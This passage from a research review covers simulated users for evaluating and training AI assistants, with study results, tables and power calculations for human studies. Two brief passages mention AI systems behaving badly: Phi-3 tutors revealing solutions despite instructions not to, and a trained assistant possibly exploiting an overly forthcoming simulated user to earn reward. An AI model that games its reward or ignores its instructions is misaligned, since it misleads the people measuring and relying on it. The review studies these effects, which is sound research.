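The simulated patients received the full scenario and an instruction that began "You are a patient. You do not have any medical knowledge." It also told them to use everyday words, keep messages short and invent no symptoms. Both losses were probably smaller with these simulated patients than with people. A language model with a list of symptoms in its prompt tends to pass them on, as simulated customers did with their order numbers. GPT-4o also keeps its medical knowledge when a prompt says it has none. Given these scenarios directly, it named a relevant condition 94.7% of the time, so it was presumably better than most people at recognizing a good suggestion in a list. Even so, simulated patients named a relevant condition much less often than the models did alone.

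The simulated patients also varied too little to be used to estimate what share of real people would get a scenario wrong. Each of the three models was run ten times on each of the ten scenarios, and in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patients chose the right level of care either every time or never.

Simulated patients' results also did not reliably predict which scenarios people would find hard. For level of care, the regression slopes ranged from 0.20 to 0.33. A slope of 0.33 means people were about 33 percentage points more accurate on a scenario that simulated patients always got right than on one that simulated patients always got wrong. For naming conditions, the slopes were all slightly below zero. With only ten scenarios per model, the uncertainty is large, so a modest relationship could have gone undetected.

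One response is to make simulated patients communicate worse. *VeriSim* (2026) adds realistic kinds of confusion to what they say while trying to keep the medical facts true. This lowered the score of Meditron-70B, a medical language model, from 78.4 to 62.8. Human evaluators rated the realism of the conversations at 4.05 out of 5. The drop is in the right direction, but its size depends on how much confusion the designers add, and only results from real patients could show how much is realistic. The added confusion also mainly affects how simulated patients describe their symptoms, so they may still be unrealistically good at choosing from the answers.

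Researchers still use simulated patients. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) tested a tool that advises patients how urgently they need care. GPT-5.2 ran one version of the tool, simulated the patient, and served as a judge alongside human raters, so the tool, patient and judge may have shared blind spots.

### Doctors, citations and questions

Later studies with doctors have been more favorable. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors answered 70.8% of questions correctly alone and 82.6% with a language model. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 randomized trial in which AI improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, although doctors and AI together did not clearly outperform the AI alone. Doctors know what to tell a model and can judge the reply, so these results don't apply to patients.

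The study of 46 physicians also shows why the second loss is hard to fix. When the model's advice came with a citation that the physician judged to support it, physicians who had been wrong adopted correct advice 77% of the time, up from 34%, but those who had been right resisted incorrect advice only 35% of the time, down from 92%. More convincing answers would probably make patients more likely to accept both good and bad suggestions.

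The first loss may be easier to reduce, because an assistant can ask questions. Doctors rely heavily on doing so. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 cases, doctors had already reached the diagnosis they would finally accept after reading the referral letter and questioning the patient. The paper proposes testing whether a chatbot asks the key questions before it gives advice.

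*Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) tested such an assistant with 130 people, who brought their own health questions. The assistant tried to find out what each person needed before answering, which the baseline model was not designed to do. People preferred it for helpfulness, tailoring and even efficiency, despite the extra turns. This is some evidence from real users that working out someone's situation is better than answering the question as worded. But the study measured people's preferences, not whether they reached the right decision, which is where the Oxford participants had trouble.

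### Simulated users that learned from people's mistakes

Multiple-choice questions allow a cleaner test because everyone agrees on the answer. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) had people talk to GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B before answering questions from MMLU, a common test for language models. The 396 questions covered mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, and the full data set has 7,336 conversations. Participants earned ten cents for each correct answer.

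The two models differed by 25 percentage points when tested alone. When people used them, the gap was 9 points if they went straight to the chatbot and 5 if they first tried the question themselves. The stronger model stayed ahead, but if it cost more, a company might reasonably have decided that the smaller gap didn't justify the price.

People lost information here too, mostly when putting the question to the model. Chang and colleagues looked at over 300 conversations in which the person answered wrongly, although GPT-4o answered the same question correctly in all 50 attempts when given its full text. The model gave the correct answer in 36% of these conversations, no clear answer in 43% and a wrong answer in 21%. Often the person had asked a related question or left out a number needed to solve the problem. People lost less information after the model replied than in the medical trial,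 probably because matching a clear answer to one of four options is easier than choosing between diagnoses.

The team then built a simulated user from GPT-4o. It received the question, wrote a first message, and after each reply either wrote another message or chose an answer. One version used only a prompt, and the other was fine-tuned on people's conversations about 237 of the questions. The team tested both on the other 159 questions, comparing the simulated users' accuracy on each question with people's.

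| How the team predicted people's accuracy | Correlation, GPT-4o | Correlation, Llama | Average error, GPT-4o | Average error, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full question | 0.49 | 0.61 | 20 points | 20 points |
| Prompted simulated user | 0.41 | 0.39 | 19 points | 23 points |
| Fine-tuned simulated user | 0.63 | 0.65 | 15 points | 17 points |

The prompted simulated user predicted which questions people would get right less accurately than asking the model directly, without a simulated user. It rarely made the mistakes people make, so it scored 100% on far too many questions. Fine-tuning fixed much of this. With Llama, however, the fine-tuned user's correlation with human results was only slightly higher than that from asking the model directly, and the clearer gain was smaller prediction errors.

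Even a perfect simulator would not reach a correlation of 1, because human accuracy on some questions is calculated from only five answers, but it should come much closer than 0.65. The fine-tuned simulated user was tested on new questions, but with the same two chatbots and format as in training. The test therefore does not show whether the simulator works with other chatbots, which a company would need to know before using it to evaluate a new one.

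### Tutors and writing assistants

Many conversations have no answer key, so researchers have to rely on ratings. For *SimulatorArena*, 107 online workers held 909 conversations with nine assistants. In 450 conversations the assistant tutored them on a math problem, and in 459 it helped them write an email, a blog post or a story. The workers chose their own problem or topic, spent over 20 minutes on average and rated the assistant from 1 to 10.

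The team tested a simulated user in three steps:

1. The simulated user gets a participant's problem or topic and talks to the same assistant.
2. A separate copy of GPT-4o rates the assistant in that conversation from 1 to 10.
3. The team compares this rating with the participant's, after adjusting for people who generally give high or low ratings.

The basic simulated user was GPT-4o with a description of the task and an instruction to think before writing. Other versions added a profile of the participant, which could cover which mathematical ideas they understood, what they wanted from the document, how they wrote and how they interacted, such as whether they asked for clarification. In tutoring, the basic simulated user wrote 90 words per message, while people wrote about 16. Adding a profile of the person's interaction style reduced the simulated user's messages to 24 words.

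The table gives rank correlations with the human ratings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The results shown use the profile that worked best for each task, which was interaction style for math and all the profile information for documents.

| What the ratings cover | Math, no profile | Math, profile | Documents, no profile | Documents, profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single conversations | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
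| 27 groups of conversations | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Nine whole assistants | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

Each of the 27 groups combines one assistant with one difficulty level or document type. *SimulatorArena* treats the group-level results as the main ones, and the profiles clearly helped there.

Some of that help may be artificial. GPT-4o wrote each profile from the participant's real conversation with the same assistant that the simulated user would then talk to. If the assistant was confusing, the profile might describe a person who often asks for clarification or gets frustrated, which would move the simulated rating closer to the participant's. Basing the profile on the same person's conversation with a different assistant would be a fairer test.

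More humanlike messages did not always give better ratings. In math, a judge found it hardest to distinguish real users from a simulated version that copied their writing style and message length. That version's correlation over the 27 groups was 0.63, compared with 0.77 for the interaction-style profile, which was easier to detect.

### One conversation and a whole assistant

The same simulated users look poor at predicting one conversation and excellent at ranking math tutors. Averaging explains most of this. Suppose each rating, human or simulated, is the assistant's true quality plus independent noise. If single ratings correlate at r, then averages over n conversations correlate at

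R = n·r / (1 + (n − 1)·r).

With r = 0.36 and 50 conversations per assistant, the calculated R is 0.97, a little higher than the measured 0.88. This may be because a simulated user misjudges an assistant in the same way every time, an error that averaging can't remove.

Results from single conversations are noisy because people differ. In 34 cases, two participants worked on the same math problem with the same assistant. Their ratings differed by more than a point in 56% of cases, and in 35% only one of them reached the correct answer. When two participants' results differ, no simulated user could predict both from the problem and the assistant alone.

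Averaging ratings helps rank assistants only if the assistants really differ. In the writing task, participants gave seven of the nine assistants average scores between 8.45 and 8.82. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, an average of 51 ratings has a standard error of 0.21, so these seven could easily rank in a different order if the study were repeated. The other two, versions of Microsoft's Phi-3, scored 5.92 and 7.45. The ordinary correlation between the simulated users' scores and the participants' scores, which reflects the size of the gaps, was 0.93. The simulated users could therefore identify a bad writing assistant, but neither they nor 51 people could reliably rank the good ones.

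The same caution applies to newer models. *SimulatorArena* used its best simulated users to rank 18 assistants, and GPT-5 came first, but no people rated the newer assistants. As a math tutor, GPT-5 scored 8.89 and GPT-4o scored 8.84, a gap much too small to trust.

A tutor may also get a high rating without teaching anything. People who worked with the medium-sized Phi-3 reached the correct answer 79% of the time, the highest rate of the nine, but gave it almost the lowest rating. The Phi-3 models sometimes gave away the solution despite instructions not to. Neither the rating nor the answer shows whether the student could solve the next problem alone.

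### Training a simulated user to give ratings

In *SimulatorArena*, one model plays the user and another gives the rating. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, each model does both. The models are three sizes of Google's Gemma 3, trained on about 130,000 real conversations with ChatGPT. Before each new user message, the model writes the user's private reaction to the last answer, including the rating.

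Real users had not recorded such reactions, so Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote them based on the conversations. Users' replies often gave little evidence of their reactions, since Gemini classified 85% of the replies as neutral, 14% as criticism and 1% as praise.

To check the models' ratings against people's, the team had the models rate every answer in each human *SimulatorArena* conversation and compared the average with the participant's own rating.

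| Model | Math, prompted | Math, trained | Documents, prompted | Documents, trained | All, prompted | All, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.38 |

Training helped most with documents and with the smaller models. For the largest model, the overall gain was not statistically significant, and its math ratings got slightly worse.

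This task is easier than the one in *SimulatorArena*, because the models read the real conversation between the participant and the assistant instead of simulating a new one. Yet the correlations are only a little higher than the 0.33 to 0.36 for single simulated conversations. Much of the difficulty in predicting a single rating therefore seems to come from how people judge an assistant, so more realistic messages alone would probably not raise the correlations for simulated conversations much.

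## Training an assistant on simulated users and testing it on real ones

In a study by Suh and colleagues, 283 people compared assistants that were all copies of the same model. The trained copies differed only in the simulated user used for training.

### The training loop

Each copy started as Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model with 3 billion parameters. A training run repeated these steps about 300 times:

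1. The program picks 64 conversations from WildChat and takes a short summary of what each user wanted.
2. For each summary, the simulated user and the assistant hold five separate conversations of up to five exchanges. The simulated user knows the summary, but the assistant sees only the messages.
3. Two other language models read each conversation and the summary, then score the assistant's helpfulness from 0 to 10. The average score is the reward.
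4. The program adjusts the assistant so that replies like those in the better conversations become more likely.

The last step uses GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares conversations about the same request. In its simplest form, the credit for conversation i is

Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄,

where rᵢ is its reward and r̄ is the average for the group. If five conversations score 5, 6, 7, 7 and 10, the average is 7. The last conversation gets a credit of +3, so its replies become more likely, while the first gets −2. An easy request earns no extra credit, because all five conversations about it score well.

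This training loop doesn't check whether the simulated user is realistic. If the simulated user responds to a confusing reply with a clear, patient follow-up, the conversation can still score well, and training then does little to make the assistant's replies clearer.

### Four training partners and 283 people

Three of the training partners were role-playing users. The plain version wrote every message itself. The second started with a real user's opening message and wrote the rest. The third did the same but also had a randomly chosen persona, such as an impatient person or a careless typist. The fourth partner was the same 14-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on real users' messages, and it also started with a real opening message.

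Suh and colleagues first tested the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 tasks in which the assistant writes the last reply in a recorded conversation with a real user. Language models check the reply against a list of about 11 requirements. In the table, an assistant wins a task if its reply meets more requirements than the untrained assistant's, and ties count as half a win.

| Training partner | Requirements met | Wins against untrained, WildBench | Wins against untrained, people |
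|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 51.1% | – | – |
| Plain role-playing user | 53.6% | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Role-playing, real opening | 56.6% | 59.9% | Not tested |
| Role-playing, real opening and personas | 57.7% | 61.3% | Not tested |
| Fine-tuned user model | 61.5% | 68.4% | 58.1% |

In the human study, each participant chose a topic for a blog post, a story or a personal statement, and worked on it for at least five turns. At every turn, two unnamed assistants replied side by side, and the conversation continued from the reply the participant preferred. Participants preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulated user to the one trained with the plain role-playing simulated user, by 57.3% to 42.7%. They often called its writing more personal and more aware of the context, though some found it too long. They found the other assistant thorough but stiff, with too many bullet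 points.

This is good evidence that the choice of simulated user matters, but of the three assistants trained with role-playing users, people tried only the one trained with the weakest. Besides not being fine-tuned, that simulated user wrote its own opening messages, unlike the fine-tuned one. On WildBench, real opening messages account for 3.0 points of the 7.9-point gap between the assistants trained with these two simulated users. Having people try the assistant trained with the persona version would have tested role-playing more fairly, and the gap would probably have been smaller.

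The simulated user may also matter most for writing tasks. On WildBench, the fine-tuned user's advantage over the plain role-playing user was 12.9 points for creative writing and 10.2 for editing. The difference was not significant for math or coding, which depend more on whether the assistant can find the right answer than on how it handles the conversation.

The team trained only one assistant per partner at each of two sizes, so the confidence intervals don't account for random variation between training runs. The smaller assistants, with 1.5 billion parameters, ranked in the same order on WildBench, which makes chance a less likely explanation for the ranking. Both sizes are very small by current standards, and all the conversations were in English. A stronger assistant might already handle the vague or awkward messages that these had to learn to deal with.

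### Testing with unfamiliar simulated users

Suh and colleagues also paired every assistant with every simulated user. They added a simulated user that no assistant had trained with. This one was fine-tuned on later conversations between people and newer versions of ChatGPT. The table gives the judges' scores, rescaled from 0 to 100.

| Simulated user in the test | Untrained | Trained with plain role-playing | Trained with real openings | Trained with personas | Trained with fine-tuned user |
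|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain role-playing | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-playing, real opening | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Role-playing, personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Fine-tuned, newer data | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

When tested with the plain role-playing user, the assistant trained with that user and the one trained with the fine-tuned user score almost the same (88.5 and 88.7). When they are tested with the fine-tuned user, the gap is 9.6 points. The role-playing user's orderly follow-ups rarely create difficult situations, so testing with it alone can't reveal that an assistant handles such situations badly. The fine-tuned user withholds information and writes more ambiguous messages, as real users do.

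With the fine-tuned user as test partner, the gap also grew with the length of the conversation. Scores fell in longer conversations, and they fell faster for the assistant trained with a role-playing user and real openings than for the one trained with the fine-tuned user. With the role-playing user as test partner, the gap stayed about the same. This fits the idea that an assistant unfamiliar with real behavior has more trouble as a conversation goes on, but the longer conversations may also have involved harder requests. Real people's preference for the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user also tended to grow with each turn, though the results for individual turns are too noisy to be sure.

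Testing with a different simulated user costs much less than a human study, and here it ranked the two trained assistants as people did. It was less reliable for judging whether training had helped at all. The assistant trained with the plain role-playing user beat the untrained one by 12 points with both fine-tuned users, but people had no preference between the two assistants. One likely reason is that the same two judges scored both the training and the test, so an assistant that had learned to write the thorough, tidy replies they liked would keep that advantage with any simulated user. The test with newer data also can't rule out faults that both fine-tuned users share, since the team built them from the same model in the same way.

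### Larger simulated users, or none

Using a larger model to play the user brought little benefit. With personas, assistants met 57.7% of WildBench's requirements when trained with the original 14-billion-parameter model, 57.5% with a newer model of the same size and 59.2% with a newer 32-billion-parameter model. Suh and colleagues conclude that scaling didn't help, though the assistant trained with the largest model narrowly beat the one trained with the newer 14-billion-parameter model (53.3%, ±2.7 points).

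Assistants trained with fine-tuned simulated users of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters met 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8%, respectively. Most of this gain came from the step to 32 billion. A larger model can learn more about how people write when it trains on their messages. A prompt gives it no such examples, so the extra capacity may only make its messages more fluent.

*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* found a much smaller difference between the two kinds of simulated user, though it did not test its assistants with real people. A 1.5-billion-parameter assistant met 28.8% of WildBench's requirements before training, 39.8% after training with a role-playing user, and 40.6% after training with a fine-tuned one. Repeated tests of the same assistant varied by up to about a point, so the 0.8-point gap could be chance. For an assistant of the same size, Suh and colleagues had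 found a gap of 5.1 points when both simulated users started with real opening messages. The newer study used smaller simulated users and rewarded every reply instead of the whole conversation, so it is hard to say which change explains the smaller gap. When the fine-tuned user also rated the replies, the assistant reached 41.4% with less than half the computation, because training no longer needed a separate judge.

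Another option is to train without a simulated user. Suh and colleagues had an assistant write the next reply in recorded conversations and rewarded each reply on its own. This assistant tied with the one trained with the fine-tuned user on WildBench and beat all those trained with role-playing users, though WildBench favors it by using the same format as its training. In conversations with the five simulated users, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher than the one trained on recordings. That gain is small, and without a comparison on real users, a developer who has recordings can't be sure it justifies the extra work of simulating conversations.

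Newer methods go beyond fine-tuning to make the training partner more realistic. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) trains the simulated user further against a program that keeps learning to tell simulated conversations from real ones. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) also rewards replies that are hard to distinguish from a real user's, and had 360 people try to pick out the real ones. Greater realism may not always make a simulated user a better training partner. Among the simulated users of Suh and colleagues, only some measures of realism, such as message length and when the user ended the conversation, tracked how good the trained assistant was.

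### Learning which questions to ask

Role-playing users can work well for a narrower job. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant to ask about details missing from a request for an image. They started with detailed descriptions of photographs, removed 1 to 15 details from each, and had a language model turn the rest into a short request. In one example, the request mentions a yellow caution sign but not the black horse and buggy on it.

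The simulated user could see the full description but had instructions to answer only what the assistant asked. After asking its questions, the assistant wrote its own description, and its reward was the share of hidden details that this description contained. An assistant that recovered six of eight details would get 0.75.

When allowed one question per hidden detail, the untrained assistant, Qwen3-8B, recovered 27.7% of the details on new images, and the trained one recovered 78.2%. Without questions, they recovered 14.8% and 13.6% respectively, so training had improved the assistant's questions rather than its guesses.

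The assistant might have learned to exploit a simulated user that gave too much away. Pranav M R and colleagues checked 667 of the simulated user's answers and found that only 1% of the hidden details in them were volunteered. But 31% of the answers gave two or more hidden details, although the simulated user was supposed to give one at a time. This rewarded broad questions, such as what the background should include. The check used the same language model that had played the user and judged the descriptions, so it could have missed some faults.

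The team then tested the trained and untrained assistants with 76 people. Each participant saw a photograph, wrote a request for an image like it, and answered questions until they chose to stop or reached a limit of 15. They did this three times with each assistant. A program measured how much closer the final description and image were to the originals than the participant's first request was. The similarity score it used had a maximum of 1.

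| Average per round | Untrained assistant | Trained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in similarity, description | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| Gain in similarity, image | 0.009 | 0.016 |
| Questions answered | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| Words exchanged | 195 | 267 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |

With real users, answering questions helped about twice as much with the trained assistant as with the untrained one, a statistically significant difference. The trained assistant also did better with simulated users, but its lead with real users was only about a tenth as large for descriptions and a seventh as large for images. Real users had less left to add, since their opening requests had a median of 74 words, and they answered far fewer questions than the simulated user, which answered eight or nine per image in the main test.

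Both assistants asked questions, so the study shows the value of asking better questions but doesn't show whether asking is better than following the request as worded. Participants could also see the photograph throughout, and someone with only a rough idea of the picture she wants might find broad questions harder to answer.

### People stopped sooner

The simulation did not predict that people would answer fewer questions with the better assistant. Pranav M R and colleagues had built an impatient simulated user whose patience p, the number of questions it would answer, followed

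P(p ≤ b) = (b/B)^1.5,

where B is the most questions the assistant may ask. With a limit of eight, this user has a 35% chance of stopping by the fourth question. But the program drew p before the conversation began, so the quality of the questions could not affect it.

The team suggests that real participants may have stopped once they felt they had said enough. They may also have stopped because the trained assistant's questions were more work, since the questions were about 21 words longer and people's answers were about 17 words longer. The shorter total time makes the first explanation more plausible, but the team didn't ask participants why they stopped.

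Training with the impatient user didn't help either. In tests with impatient simulated users and one question per hidden detail, the assistant trained this way recovered 65.9% of the details, compared with 69.1% for the assistant trained with a patient user. The team reasonably used this result to choose which assistant to test with people. But real impatience works differently from the simulated kind, so the result doesn't show that training for impatience is useless.

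### When a role-playing user was good enough

The plain role-playing user in the experiment by Suh and colleagues had nearly the same instructions as the one in *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and more successful project. In *CollabLLM*, GPT-4o-mini played users who wanted help with documents, code and math, with instructions to be vague at first, make occasional mistakes and avoid effort. The assistant was Llama 3.1 8B.

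Rewarding an assistant only for its immediate reply discourages questions, because asking a question doesn't complete the task. Wu and colleagues therefore simulated the next two exchanges several times after each possible reply and averaged the scores of the resulting conversations. The score combined success at the task, a penalty for length and a language model's rating of how interactive the assistant was. In one coding example, the untrained assistant removed common words from a text without asking whether the user wanted that. The trained assistant asked about the user's preferences and wrote a correct program.

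With simulated users, the best version improved task performance by an average of 18.5% over an untrained model prompted to ask questions. The percentage gains are relative to low scores. Math accuracy, for example, rose from 12.5% to 16.5%. The rating for interactivity rose by 46.3%, but training had rewarded that rating directly, and GPT-4o-mini played the user in both training and testing.

The trained assistant also did better with real users. Wu and colleagues had 201 people write a document over at least eight turns, each with one of three assistants. Of those who used the trained assistant, 56.9% rated their document "very good", compared with 39.3% for the untrained one. The reported 17.6% increase in satisfaction matches the difference between these figures, so it appears to describe top ratings rather than the average rating. The percentages fit groups of 58 and 61 people, which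 would make the difference only about twice its standard error. People also finished 10.4% faster with the trained assistant.

Prompting the untrained model to ask questions was less successful. People took about 6% longer with the prompt than without it, and some complained that the model kept asking the same things. People liked that the untrained model without the prompt did exactly what they asked, but one complained that it "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". These results are some evidence from real users that finding out what a writer wants can be better than following each request as worded, as long as the assistant asks useful questions.

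| | Suh and colleagues | Wu and colleagues | Pranav M R and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the simulated user knew | Short summary of a goal | Full task, with a finished document for writing | Full description of an image |
| Main reward | Judges' rating of helpfulness | Task success, brevity and interactivity | Share of hidden details recovered |
| How people compared assistants | Side by side at every turn | One assistant each | Each assistant in separate rounds |
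| Result with people | No detectable gain | Higher ratings, less time | Gain in similarity about doubled |

In both successful cases, the simulated user had a detailed target, and the reward included a check of the result against that target. A simulated user with a detailed target mainly answers questions about what is in its prompt, which language models do well. They are worse at inventing what a person would say next, which the simulated user has to do when it is given only a short summary.

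The way people compared the assistants may also have affected the results. In the side-by-side study, even a good question gets an answer only if the participant prefers it to the other assistant's draft. This would put an assistant that had learned to ask first at a disadvantage, whereas in the other two studies it could use the answers.

These explanations are plausible but untested, because the three projects also used different assistants and tasks. Neither of the successful projects trained a second assistant with a fine-tuned simulated user, so a more realistic partner might have produced larger gains in those tasks too.

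## How many participants a study needs

In Suh and colleagues' experiment, people had no detectable preference between an untrained assistant and one trained with a role-playing user. The two assistants may have been equally good, or the study may have been too small to show which was better. The same doubt applies to many ties and small gaps in studies with people, and some arithmetic shows how serious the doubt is in each case.

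### Power, significance and effect size

A study that compares two agents can find a difference that doesn't exist, or miss one that does. The significance level is the risk researchers accept of finding a difference when there is none, usually 5%. Statistical power is the probability of detecting a difference of a given size if it exists. Most researchers aim for 80%, a convention that *Have I Got the Power?* (Bartlett, Edmunds and colleagues, 2022) traces to the statistician Jacob Cohen.

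The usual measure of effect size is

d = (average score with agent A − average score with agent B) / σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of people's scores. If the averages are 70 and 60 and the standard deviation is 20, d is 0.5.

Suppose n people try each agent. The measured difference then has a standard error of σ√(2/n), and it counts as significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Chance pushes a measured difference more than 0.84 standard errors below the true one only 20% of the time. For 80% power, the true difference must therefore be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors, which gives

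n = 2 × 2.80² / d² = 15.7 / d².

At d = 0.5, each agent needs about 63 people. An exact calculation gives 64, the same number that *MOFU* (2025), a study of a fluffy robot that expands and contracts, calculated for this effect size. Finding an effect half as large takes four times as many people. At d = 0.5, raising power to 90% takes 84 people per agent, and raising it to 95% takes 104.

The 60-person cooking-game study by Carroll and colleagues had 20 people per agent, so a difference between two agents had to be about 0.9 standard deviations (d = 0.9) to have an 80% chance of being detected. Comparing three agents in pairs takes three tests, and correcting the significance level for this raises the figure to about 1.0. However, each person played in several kitchens, and averaging a person's scores reduces the noise. If a person's scores in different games correlate at 0.3, the standard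 deviation of a five-game average is about two thirds that of a single game. A difference of 0.9 standard deviations in the average is then about 0.6 standard deviations of a single game, which is still large.

### When each person tries both agents

In a within-subjects design, each participant tries every agent, so a skilled player raises both agents' scores and the skill cancels out. The effect size is now the average difference divided by the standard deviation of each person's own difference. Call it d′. The number of people needed is

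n = 7.85 / d′².

If a person's two scores correlate at r, then d′ = d / √(2(1 − r)), and the formula becomes n = 15.7(1 − r)/d². The table shows the total number of people needed to detect a difference of d = 0.5 between two agents.

| Design | Total people |
|---|---|
| Each person tries one agent | 126 |
| Each tries both, r = 0 | 63 |
| Each tries both, r = 0.3 | 44 |
| Each tries both, r = 0.5 | 32 |
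| Each tries both, r = 0.8 | 13 |

Even with no correlation the number halves, because everyone supplies two scores. For the smaller samples, an exact calculation adds about two people.

In an example from Bartlett and colleagues with d = 0.46, switching to a within-subjects design cuts the sample from 152 people to 40. They use 0.46 in both calculations, which is right only if the correlation between each person's scores in the two conditions is 0.5. At a correlation of 0.2, the within-subjects design would need about 60 people, and at 0.8 about 15. Researchers seldom know this correlation in advance, but a pilot study can give a rough estimate.

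The same sample can therefore be adequate for one question and far too small for another. *Bloom* (2025), a study of software that uses a language model to help people change their behavior, had 54 participants. The study could detect effects of 0.39 for one hypothesis and 0.78 for another. These figures match the formulas for comparing people with themselves and for comparing two groups of 27, respectively. Phone health apps typically have effects of about 0.3, which is too small for the study to detect reliably with either comparison.

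Within-subjects designs have drawbacks too, since people get better with practice or tire. Suppose agent A is 5 points better, and each person's own difference varies with a standard deviation of 10 points, so d′ is 0.5 and 32 people are enough. Now suppose practice adds 10 points to whichever agent comes second. If half the people start with each agent, the average difference is still 5 points, but the practice effect raises the standard deviation to about 14 and the number of people needed to about 63. An analysis that accounts for order brings that number back down almost to 32. Wang, Eiselmayer and colleagues (2020), in *Argus*, point out that standard power calculators reduce practice and fatigue to a few standard deviations. They built a tool that simulates these effects, so that researchers can see how different orders would affect a study's power.

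Learning that depends on which agent came first is harder to deal with. Suppose playing with A first adds 8 points to a person's later score with B, while playing with B first adds only 2 points to the later score with A. The study will then understate A's advantage by 3 points on average, however many people take part. This is a risk with assistive agents because people learn to work around some agents more than others. A researcher can check by comparing only scores with the first agent each person tried, but this gives up most of the design's savings in participants.

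### Success rates and preferences

For success rates p₁ and p₂, the number of independent conversations needed with each agent is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

A study needs about 390 conversations per agent to distinguish a 67% success rate from a 76% one. Success rates on τ-bench differed by about that much when researchers changed only the model playing the customer. Detecting even a fairly large simulation error in a comparison of two agents would therefore take nearly 800 human conversations.

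In *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, people tried two customer-service agents, which succeeded 36.4% and 29.5% of the time. If those were the true rates, a study would need about 725 conversations per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This study had about 120 per agent, which lowers the chance to about 21%, so its result would be weak evidence about which agent is better, whichever came out ahead.

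Even when people compare two agents directly, side by side, telling a 58% win rate from 50% takes about 304 independent choices. That is a large number for detecting a preference that a developer might well care about.

### Several answers from one person

Choices by the same person are usually not independent. Someone who likes short replies may pick the same assistant five times in a row, and the fourth and fifth choices then reveal little that the first didn't. Researchers measure this with the intra-class correlation, the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between people. If each person makes m choices and the intra-class correlation is ρ, the number of choices needed grows by a factor of

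1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With five choices per person and ρ = 0.2, the factor is 1.8, so 304 choices become about 548, or 110 people.

Suh and colleagues collected at least 450 choices from at least 90 people for each pair of assistants. If the choices were independent, 450 would give 93% power to detect a 58% win rate, but with a correlation of ρ = 0.2 between the same person's choices, the power drops to about 72%. The interval around their 58.1% result, from 54.3% to 61.8%, is slightly narrower than 450 independent yes-or-no choices would give, even though they calculated it by resampling whole conversations, which accounts for clustering. Ties, which count as half a win, probably helped, and some people may have continued past five turns, but each person's choices were probably also less correlated than 0.2.

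People can also affect one another. In *Limits of Large Language Models in Debating Humans* (2024), people and language-model agents played discussion games together. The study reports 17 of these games but over 100 participant data points, roughly six per game, and calculates different statistical power for games, participants and single interactions. If opinions within a game have an intra-class correlation of 0.1, 100 data points are equivalent to about 67 independent ones, and at 0.5 to about 29. Treating participants as independent assumes a correlation of zero, which seems unlikely when players are trying to persuade one another.

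### More simulated episodes

A team may run thousands of simulated episodes and then test 50 people per agent. The large number of episodes can make the simulated results extremely precise, but it doesn't make the human results any more precise.

In the first invented example in this reference, two agents succeeded 80% and 70% of the time in simulation, and 62% and 56% of the time with people. With 1,000 simulated episodes per agent, the simulated gap has a standard error of 1.9 points. With 50 people per agent, the human gap has a standard error of 9.8 points. The estimated change in the gap between simulation and people is subject to both errors, so its standard error is √(1.9² + 9.8²), or 10.0 points. Running 100,000 simulated episodes per agent instead of 1,000 lowers this to 9.8 points.

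The combined error determines how precisely a study can measure differential bias. In the second invented example, where the ranking reversed, that bias was 16 points. Detecting a bias of that size with 80% power takes nearly 170 people per agent with 1,000 simulated episodes, and about 150 with unlimited episodes. Smaller biases take many more people to detect. Simulated results can reduce the number of participants needed only if they help predict outcomes for individual people or tasks, and adding more episodes doesn't guarantee that.

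### Training runs are a second source of chance

A setting called the seed determines the random numbers from which a neural network's training starts. Two agents trained the same way with different seeds can behave differently. If a study uses one agent per training method, its participants can show which of those agents is better but not necessarily which method is, because the better method could have produced the worse agent by chance.

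Suh and colleagues tested one assistant per simulated user with people. Their 58.1% win rate has a standard error of about 1.9 points from sampling people. If retraining the same assistant with new seeds produced true win rates with a standard deviation of 4 points, the combined standard error would be 4.4 points, and the lead over 50% would no longer be significant. Nobody measured the real variation between seeds with people, so it could be much smaller. But recruiting more participants would not reduce the uncertainty from seeds, since they would all be judging the same assistant.

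A better approach is to divide the same participants among agents from several training runs of each method. Suppose people's scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, and agents trained by the same method differ with a standard deviation of 3 points. With one agent and 100 people per method, the gap between methods has a standard error of 4.7 points, and adding more people could not reduce it below 4.2. With five agents per method and 20 people per agent, the standard error falls to 2.8 points.

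### How small studies exaggerate effects and produce false reversals

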